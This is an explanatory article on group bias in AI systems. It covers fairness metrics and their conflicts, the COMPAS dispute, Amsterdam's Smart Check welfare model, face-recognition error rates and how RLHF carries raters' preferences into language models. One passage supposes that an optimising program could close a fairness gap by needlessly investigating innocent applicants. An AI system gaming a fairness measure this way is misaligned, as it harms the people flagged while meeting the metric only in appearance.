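# Group bias and fairness in AI systems, and whether training can decide whose welfare counts

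## What does it mean for an AI system to treat groups of people differently?

Employers, lenders, hospitals, police forces and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for tasks such as ranking job applicants, estimating who will repay a loan, identifying patients who need extra care, and comparing a face with a photograph. Research on whether these systems serve some groups worse than others, usually called algorithmic fairness, grew quickly after 2016. Most of it divides people by race, sex, age or disability. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since widened the subject, because the same model may screen a résumé for one user and discuss a symptom with another.

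"Treating groups differently" can mean at least three things, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. The first is unequal error. For example, a face matcher at an airport gate, which compares each traveller with a passport photograph, might wrongly turn away one light-skinned man in a hundred but one dark-skinned woman in ten. Nobody benefits when these women are turned away, and a better matcher would help them without making anyone else worse off.

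A résumé screener that advances 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women allocates interviews unequally. Interviews are scarce, so giving one to an applicant usually means denying one to someone else. Whether the gap is unfair depends on other facts, such as how well qualified the men and women who applied were, and researchers have proposed competing formal measures for deciding this.

An AI system can also treat people differently by giving their welfare unequal moral weight. For example, a vehicle controller that cannot avoid a collision might steer to spare a child at greater risk to an adult. It may detect both people and estimate both risks correctly, but its decision rule gives more weight to the child's injury than to the adult's. A car whose camera fails to detect dark-skinned pedestrians would also endanger some people more than others, but its engineers would need better images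 of those pedestrians to fix the problem. To make the first car weigh injuries equally, engineers would have to change its decision rule.

### How a predictive model learns

A lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. It gathers records of past borrowers, each of which pairs some features (income, credit history, existing debts) with a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict. The label is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the records through the formula, compares each prediction with its label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce a single measure of the mistakes, called the training objective. One common objective is the average of (r − y)² over all the records, where r is the predicted chance of repayment and y is the label.

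The result is a score, which somebody still has to turn into a decision. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) derive the best cut-off from the loss each kind of mistake causes. If a lender loses as much by turning away a good borrower as by accepting a bad one, it minimizes its average loss by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is above one half. If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the cut-off rises to 0.8, where a 20% chance of the larger loss balances an 80% chance of the smaller one. Data can't determine how much each mistake should count, so someone chooses these values or leaves the software's defaults in place. A designer could use the same method to count a mistake about a member of one group more heavily than a mistake about a member of another, by multiplying the loss by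 a group weight.

Developers also choose which labels a model learns to predict. A court may want to know which defendants will commit another crime, but its records show only who was arrested again. Re-arrest then serves as a proxy label, a measurable outcome that developers train on in place of the one they care about. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of course notes for Stanford's MS&E 125, points out that re-arrest reflects patterns of policing as well as offending. A model can therefore predict re-arrest very accurately and still mislead a judge about crime, especially for any group that police watch more closely.

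### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token, a chunk of text about the size of a word or part of one. The training objective measures how improbable the model rated the token that actually came next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, gives the example of a model that, after the words "The study found that", might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men". The model learns these probabilities from the text rather than having them set by hand, and it learns which words tend to appear with which kinds of people in the same way. Patterns that are common in the training text become common in the output.

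At this stage developers have a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, senators, executive orders and fragments of web-page boilerplate. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

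This further training is called post-training. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, using the same next-token objective as before. OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 such examples in 2022, and developers now often use millions, many of them machine-written. Next, raters mark which of several answers to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores an answer to a prompt. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

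In the standard reward model, known in statistics as a Bradley–Terry model, if answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give a chance of one half. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A. The scores that fit best put A about 0.85 above B, and training then pushes the language model towards A for every user. The gap is 0.85 whoever the other 30 raters were. If most of them came from one religious or ethnic group, training overrides that group's preference, and the group may not have known that the choice was being made.

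This case is invented, but the worry behind it is common. A statistical treatment that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes raters' preferences as noisy and says they may differ from one rater to another. Barolo warns that post-training carries the values of particular annotators and cultures into the model. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", much like the re-arrest label, and training too hard to raise the score can make answers worse.

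Developers have varied this training method since 2022. Some adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and some have other AI systems do the rating. The fastest-growing kind of post-training rewards results that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics. A program can't verify how to weigh one person's interests against another's, so that judgement still has to come from raters, written guidelines or the original training text.

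### Protected attributes and their stand-ins

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. In the United States the list varies by statute, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, on employment, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and Congress later added pregnancy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 also covers age, marital status and the receipt of public assistance. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects anyone who has a disability, has a record of one, or is regarded as having one.

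Deleting a protected attribute from the data, which is compulsory for US credit scoring, does not reliably stop a model from using that information, because other features also carry it. In a segregated city, a postcode is a fair guide to race. First names usually reveal sex, and a browsing history gives clues to age. In text, a club membership or a turn of phrase can also indicate a protected attribute.

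A model can infer a person's group by combining many features that are each only weakly related to it. Suppose two groups of equal size differ on some feature by a fifth of a standard deviation, so that their distributions overlap almost completely. Guessing a person's group from that feature alone succeeds about 54% of the time. With 100 independent features like it, the rate is about 84%, and with 400 it is about 98%. A modern data set may hold thousands of features, and though many of them are correlated with one another, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that the protected attribute is generally redundant in large feature spaces, so a model trained without it makes essentially the same predictions. They mention that a model can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with very high accuracy. They also imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its predictions would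 beat random guessing in the United States because DNA encodes ancestry and ancestry correlates with income, even though the engineers never entered race.

A small simulation in Stanford MS&E 125 creates 5,000 people in two groups. Each person has an underlying ability to repay, a postcode-like feature that depends partly on ability and partly on group, and an outcome that depends mostly on ability and a little on group. A model given every input, including group membership, predicts average success rates of 49.9% and 60.4% for the two groups, a gap of 10.5 percentage points that matches the simulated outcomes. A model given only the postcode-like feature predicts 47.8% and 62.5%, so the gap grows to 14.7 points even though group membership is no longer an input.

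The lesson is right, but the comparison overstates it a little, because the smaller model lacks the measure of ability as well as the group label. A rough calculation from the same recipe suggests that a model that lost only the group label would show a gap of about 4 points. So deleting the label can narrow or widen a gap, depending on what other information the model has, but it seldom removes the group's influence on the predictions altogether. Removing that influence can also do harm. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that the right medication sometimes depends on race, where race correlates with an underlying cause, and that making the choice of medication independent of race can harm the patient.

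A stand-in for group membership can also give a decision-maker an excuse for unequal outcomes. In an invented case in lecture slides from EDBT (2016), a database conference, a vendor gives a good outcome to 20% of red-haired people and 60% of everyone else. When challenged, the vendor says it decides by hair length. That may be true, but it doesn't change the outcomes for red-haired people.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

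US law has two concepts for these situations, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a protected attribute. It is intentional, and roughly what most people mean by "discrimination." Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but burdens one group more than another. SHRM's *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?*, a guide for human-resources staff, gives an example of each. An employer commits disparate treatment if it tests a skill only in certain minority applicants. If it tests every applicant but the test screens out minority applicants at a higher rate, the result is disparate impact.

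An unequal result does not by itself break the law. The employer may defend the test by showing a business reason for it, and the applicant may respond that another practice would have served the same purpose with less harm. Courts developed the doctrine partly to catch intentional discrimination that nobody would admit to. The chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* recounts the case that began it, in which an employer introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect.

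Deleting a protected attribute such as race therefore stops a hiring screener from reading it off the form, but the screener can still reject one group far more often than others. Most such cases fall under disparate impact. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission became the latest agency to give up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to decide by race. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, replies in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate impact provisions in the Civil Rights Act still cover hiring by AI and are among the few tools available until Congress passes new ones.

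### Intended, unexamined and absorbed preferences

Intent also matters outside the courtroom, because a preference for one group can enter a system in quite different ways. Sometimes a person puts it there deliberately. A hospital may write a rule into its triage software that favours children, a policy it can defend in public. An employer may quietly tell a screener to mark down applicants over fifty, which is probably illegal.

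Discrimination by AI systems seems to be unintended much more often than deliberate. Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), the article that applied legal concepts of discrimination to data-driven decisions, hold that it is "almost always" an unintended product of an algorithm's use rather than a programmer's conscious choice. Unintended discrimination covers two situations that need different fixes.

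An AI system can treat groups differently because of a design choice that nobody examined. Lecture slides from the University of Washington list the definition of the task, the features and the loss function (another name for the training objective) among the places where bias can enter. For example, if nine in ten people in a data set belong to one group, developers who minimise the average error give a one-point improvement for that group nine times the weight of a one-point improvement for everyone else. They may never have thought of this as a choice about people, but they could reverse it quickly once someone pointed it out.

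A preference that a system absorbs from its data is harder to remove. St George's Hospital, in London, trained a program to reproduce its staff's evaluations of medical school applicants. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the program matched the staff's judgements 90% to 95% of the time, so it worked very well by its makers' standard. But the staff's past decisions had been racist and sexist, and the program's were too. Changing the threshold or the software would not have helped much, because the fault was in the past decisions used as labels, and the hospital had no less biased set to train on.

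Outputs alone rarely show why an AI system treats groups differently. A résumé-screening system that ranks women below men may be following an instruction, penalising employment gaps that its designers never thought about, or copying a firm's past hiring decisions. An outside tester who submits résumés and counts the interviews would see the same numbers in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the instructions, the training data and the training objective, but developers of commercial systems seldom publish all of these.

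## How is fairness measured, and why do the measures conflict?

Suppose a welfare office trains a model to flag applications that contain serious errors, and sends an investigator to everyone the model flags. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. Half the applications from group A contain a serious error, and a fifth of those from group B do. In both groups, the model catches 60% of the applications with serious errors, and 75% of its flags are correct.

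| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty applications | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Faulty but missed | 200 | 80 |
| Sound and left alone | 400 | 760 |

The office can defend the model by pointing out that it is equally sensitive and equally reliable for both groups. An applicant from group A can reply that, among people who made no serious error, the model flagged 20% in group A (100 of 500) but 5% in group B (40 of 800). Both are right about the numbers, but they disagree about which measure should be equal across the groups, and researchers have proposed many.

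### The main measures

In the formulas below, D is the model's decision (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise), Y is whether the application is actually faulty (1 if it is, 0 otherwise), and G is the person's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the model flags someone, given that they belong to group A.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The office fails this test because it flags 40% of one group and 16% of the other. The rationale is that groups should share a benefit or burden in proportion to their size, regardless of what is recorded about them, perhaps because past injustice shaped the records. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify when predicting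 crime.

Equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, requires equal error rates across groups. Among people with the same true outcome, the chance of a flag must not depend on the group: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0. The office meets the condition for y = 1, since it catches 60% of faulty applications in each group. It fails for y = 0, since its false positive rates are 20% and 5%.

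Equal opportunity, from the same paper, keeps only the condition for people who deserve the good outcome. Who they are depends on what a flag does. If a flag brings an investigation, the deserving people are those with sound applications, and the office fails. If a flag brought free help with the form, the deserving people would be those who had made errors, and the office would pass with the same counts. Because papers code outcomes differently, some define equal opportunity by false positive rates, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) does, and others by false negative rates, the share of true cases that a system misses.

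Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally reliable in each group: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). The office meets this standard, since 75% of its flags are correct in both groups. Calibration applies the same idea to every level of a risk score S: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for all s. If an official knows that a score of 7 means the same risk in both groups, they have no reason to treat people with that score differently by group. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long used calibration as a standard of fairness, and criminologists routinely check risk tools for it.

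With a yes-or-no score, calibration is the stricter of these two requirements. In the welfare office, 33% of the unflagged cases in group A had a serious error (200 of 600), compared with about 10% in group B (80 of 840), so the model is not calibrated, even though it has predictive parity. A finer score can be calibrated and still fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off.

All of these measures compare averages, so an office could satisfy any of them and still treat one applicant absurdly. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares pairs of people. It requires that |M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′), where M(x) is the probability that the model flags a person with features x, and d(x, x′) is the difference between two people in respects that matter to the decision. This is the principle of treating like cases alike, but somebody has to choose d. Corbett-Davies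 and Goel point out that the 2012 paper does not specify how to measure similarity. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everybody.

In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, which defines fairness in terms of causes. *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a conference poster on the egalitarian roots of these measures, uses a definition taken from them, under which a decision is fair only if it would be the same in any world where the person belonged to a different group. For an applicant from group A with features x, this means P(D_A = 1 | x, G = A) = P(D_B = 1 | x, G = A), where D_B is the decision the same applicant would have received as a member of group B. The moral idea is that nobody should fare worse because of the group they were born into. To apply the measure, an analyst needs a causal model of what else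 would have been different, such as the person's school, neighbourhood or income, and analysts with different models will reach different verdicts.

### Why a system cannot satisfy them all

A short calculation shows that the welfare office cannot equalise its false positive rates and keep everything else the same. For a given group, p is the share of people who are true cases, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct.

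The model catches a share 1 − FNR of the true cases, so correctly flagged people make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; with a PPV of 75%, that is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group who are not true cases, gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

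FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 5%. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is a true case.

To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5%, the office has to give up something else. If it keeps the PPV at 75%, it can catch only 15% of group A's faulty applications, or 75 out of 500. If it still catches 60%, then 92% of its flags on group A have to be correct. That would require much better information about group A, and a flag would then be more reliable for one group than for the other.

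*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in either group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third is that the same holds for people who do not have the outcome. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

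Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who don't, and suppose each is the same in every group. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If one group has a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y. If another has a base rate of 20%, x must also equal a quarter of 1 − y. Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

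If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions, but that score is useless for making decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results don't depend on how the score is computed, so a panel of human experts would face the same limit. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up.

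### The COMPAS dispute

The theorem grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool from the US company Northpointe (now equivant) that gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

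Northpointe replied that error rates were the wrong test. It argued that a high score should be equally reliable for both groups, and showed that COMPAS's high scores were. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration and found that COMPAS was also calibrated. ProPublica's own analysis had already supported Northpointe's position, since it found that the tool correctly predicted reoffending for 59% of white and 63% of black defendants.

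Chouldechova reports base rates of 51% for black and 39% for white defendants in the data. Combining these with ProPublica's error rates gives PPVs of about 63% and 59%, so both sides' figures came from the same counts. By the identity, if the PPVs and false negative rates had been exactly equal, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9. Some critics also objected that ProPublica set its cut-off too low by counting every score of 5 or more as high risk, but Chouldechova also found large gaps at a much higher cut-off.

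Northpointe's reply explains the gap in false positive rates, but the gap still affects people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. With ProPublica's rates and a one-year difference between the two sentences, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than their white counterparts. Where a high score brings help staying out of trouble, as it does with one tool in the US federal courts, being flagged may be a benefit. The complaint would then have to be about the people the tool missed.

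According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made a mistake in building its main data set that put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake distorted the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction.

### What a false positive rate can hide

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further than Northpointe, arguing that when base rates differ, unequal false positive rates are poor evidence of unfairness. Suppose a judge has accurate risk estimates and detains every defendant whose risk of committing a violent crime is at least 25%. In the Broward data, police re-arrested 21% of black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, so a larger share of black defendants exceed the judge's threshold. Most people with a 35% risk will not commit a violent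 crime, so the judge also detains a larger share of the black defendants who would have been harmless. The false positive rates therefore differ even though the judge held everyone to the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because a decision-maker's standard shows up in cases at the margin, while an error rate also includes people far from it.

To equalise the false positive rates with the least overall harm, the judge would need to jail white defendants whose risk is above about 17% and black defendants whose risk is above about 31%. (The 2018 text prints these figures the other way round, but its discussion describes a stricter threshold for white defendants, which requires this order.) The judge would then jail white defendants with a 20% risk, despite considering that risk acceptable, and release black defendants with a 30% risk. If most victims of violence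 live near the offender, black neighbourhoods would suffer much of the resulting harm.

A tool's false positive rate can fall because its predictions get worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel blended the scores of low-risk and high-risk black defendants, a few more at a time, until the false positive rates for black and white defendants matched. By then AUC, a standard measure of predictive power, had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Which black defendants remained in detention now depended largely on chance rather than risk. The false positive rate for black defendants would also fall if police began arresting many black people for minor drug offences and judges released them as low risk. That would add defendants who would not reoffend without changing the number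 wrongly detained, so the rate would improve without any benefit to black residents.

Calibrated scores can still be unfair. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone and ignore their income and credit history. The scores would be calibrated if black and white residents of each postcode defaulted equally often, but the bank could still turn away creditworthy black applicants because of where they live. Ignoring a protected attribute can also be unfair. COMPAS scores ignored sex, and women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who relied on the scores would have detained women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

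The objection to false positive rates is mathematically correct, but how persuasive it is depends on the labels, which here are re-arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing rather than behaviour, and that policing partly explains the larger false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and concentrate on violent crime, where they expect less distortion. Their argument would be much weaker for drug offences.

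### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A fairness condition can't make a model more accurate if the model already makes the best possible use of its data, because the best rule that satisfies an extra condition can't be more accurate than the best rule without it. How much accuracy is lost is an empirical question. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that the conflict between public safety and the usual definitions of fairness can be large in Broward County.

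By contrast, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. Adjusting the models' scores after training substantially reduced disparities with almost no loss of accuracy. The two findings are compatible. People just above and just below a cut-off have nearly the same need, so a programme that swaps a few of them loses little accuracy. But a court that moves its risk cut-off from 25% to 17% for one group and to 31% for another swaps many people whose risks are quite different.

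Accuracy is measured as agreement with the labels, and the labels may be wrong. St George's Hospital measured its admissions program by how often it matched the staff's judgements, which were racist and sexist, so a fairer version would have counted as less accurate.

Some tools also predict so much less accurately than they could that the trade-off hardly arises, and they could probably be made both safer and fairer. Dutch probation services use a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the national justice inspectorate concluded the tool's risk predictions had never been accurate. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), the inspectors considered underestimating risk the most serious fault because it could have endangered the public. Researchers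 had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that the tool's use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling, but officials now say that the evidence at the time supported using neighbourhood and income.

An institution can also make two groups equal by harming one of them and helping nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose the welfare office randomly flags 133 of the 840 people in group B whom the model had cleared. About 120 of them made no serious error, so group B's false positive rate rises from 5% to 20%, the same as group A's. The office now passes a common test of fairness by investigating these innocent people, and nobody in group A is better off. No office would do this openly, but a program that searches for the easiest way to close a gap could do it unless its designers rule it out.

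In the expanded journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) find that imposing the usual definitions of fairness tends to produce policies that some other available policy would beat on every goal the decision-maker has. For example, a college that enforced these definitions in admissions would have a less diverse and less well-prepared student body than if it had pursued diversity and preparation directly.

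This counts against using equality as a fixed constraint, but much less against using these measures to find problems. When a gap comes from poor data about one group, as with the airport face matcher in the previous section, engineers can close it by improving that group's rate. Hardt and colleagues argued that a duty to equalise error rates would push developers to collect the data needed. Collecting more data would not have helped much in Broward County, because the risk estimates already had slightly more predictive power for black defendants than for white ones (an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75). People can argue on the merits for or against redistributing scarce goods such as job interviews from one group to another, but levelling down is harder to defend because nobody gains.

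### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care over these questions than most governments have. It had good reason to, because the Dutch tax and benefits authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

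Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

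Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged every score above 0.56. The designers left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

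Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account of the journalists' own tests on the model, gives these results for the version before any correction:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
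| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the city could not have made every row equal for both groups. It chose the third measure, the false positive share, because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the second as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The chosen measure showed a smaller disparity than the false positive rate did. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but 1.7 times as likely when only people who had done nothing wrong were counted.

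When the city's analysts tested the model in May 2022, it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, and found the opposite pattern. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

The team then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones among applications that deserved an investigation, and did the reverse among those that did not. This weakened the link in the data between wrongdoing and anything correlated with a migration background. In new tests, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and the model wrongly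 flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. It also seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

Other gaps had widened, however. Lighthouse Reports found that the difference in the share of wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. Full-time parents, whom the city had not looked at, already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background overall would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. A council that included welfare recipients had already asked the city to drop the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

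A 2023 pilot ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The model flagged too many applicants because its training data contained far more investigation-worthy cases than real life does, which made the cut-off of 0.56 too low. The city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports offers no firm cause for the reversal of the bias, and chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and about 15% of all applicants were wrongly flagged, a 22% gap among 1,600 people would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The project's manager wanted another year of testing.

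Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use in an entry titled *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025. The entry still includes the city's earlier statement that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

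Caseworkers are once again choosing whom to investigate, though the city's own analysis found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that going back to caseworkers was also a decision with its own bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

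## What bias has been found in face recognition and other vision systems?

Amsterdam had to rely on investigators' judgements about which applications were faulty when it measured Smart Check's errors. Face recognition is easier to test, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Government laboratories have tested it on millions of photographs, and their results are some of the clearest evidence that error rates differ between groups. There is less evidence on medical scans, vehicle cameras and image generators.

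### How face matching works

A face recognition program finds the face in a photograph, aligns it, and passes it through a neural network that turns it into a template, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person produce similar templates. The program then calculates a similarity score for two templates and declares a match if the score reaches a set threshold. Grother (2026), a scientist who tests these programs at the US standards institute, NIST, explains in the talk *Face Recognition* that the system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy. Raising it produces fewer false matches but more missed matches.

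Most systems use one threshold for everybody, because they can't adjust it to the person in the photograph. But photographs of two different people tend to get higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. One possible cause, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, is that the group was under-represented in the training images.

A small difference between two groups' average scores can cause a large difference in how often strangers are wrongly matched. Suppose that scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve, and that the threshold is four standard deviations above the average for group A. About 1 in 32,000 of group A's pairs will match. If group B's average is half a standard deviation higher, about 1 in 4,300 of its pairs will match, more than seven times the rate for group A. These errors occur even with excellent photographs. Misses depend more on how the photograph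 is taken, such as whether dark skin is poorly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall traveller.

A passport gate makes a one-to-one check, comparing a traveller with a single photograph. A false match there lets an impostor through, and a missed match delays the passport's rightful holder. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database, and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

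Searching also multiplies the chances of error. If f is the false match rate for one comparison, a search of N strangers produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when that number is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats with f at one in a million. It would wrongly match 1 visitor in 2,000, or five a day if 10,000 people came. At the same setting, a search of 19 million police photographs would produce about 19 false matches. (Some search programs don't follow this formula, and their error rates stay roughly constant as the database grows.)

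The number of false matches also depends on the make-up of the database. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If false matches happen only within groups, searching for 1,000 people from each group who aren't in the database produces about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

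### From Gender Shades to NIST's current tests

Public concern about bias in face analysis grew after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by sex and skin type, and ran them through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The programs misclassified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up audit in 2019, after the companies had updated their products, found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between about 2% and 17%. The programs tested in *Gender Shades* guessed a person's sex and did not match identities, although people often cite the study as evidence about face recognition.

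In 2019, NIST tested 189 identity-matching algorithms on about 18 million photographs and concluded that most performed differently across groups. In one-to-one checks, false match rates were often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. However, some developers supplied highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives, according to NIST's summary, reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

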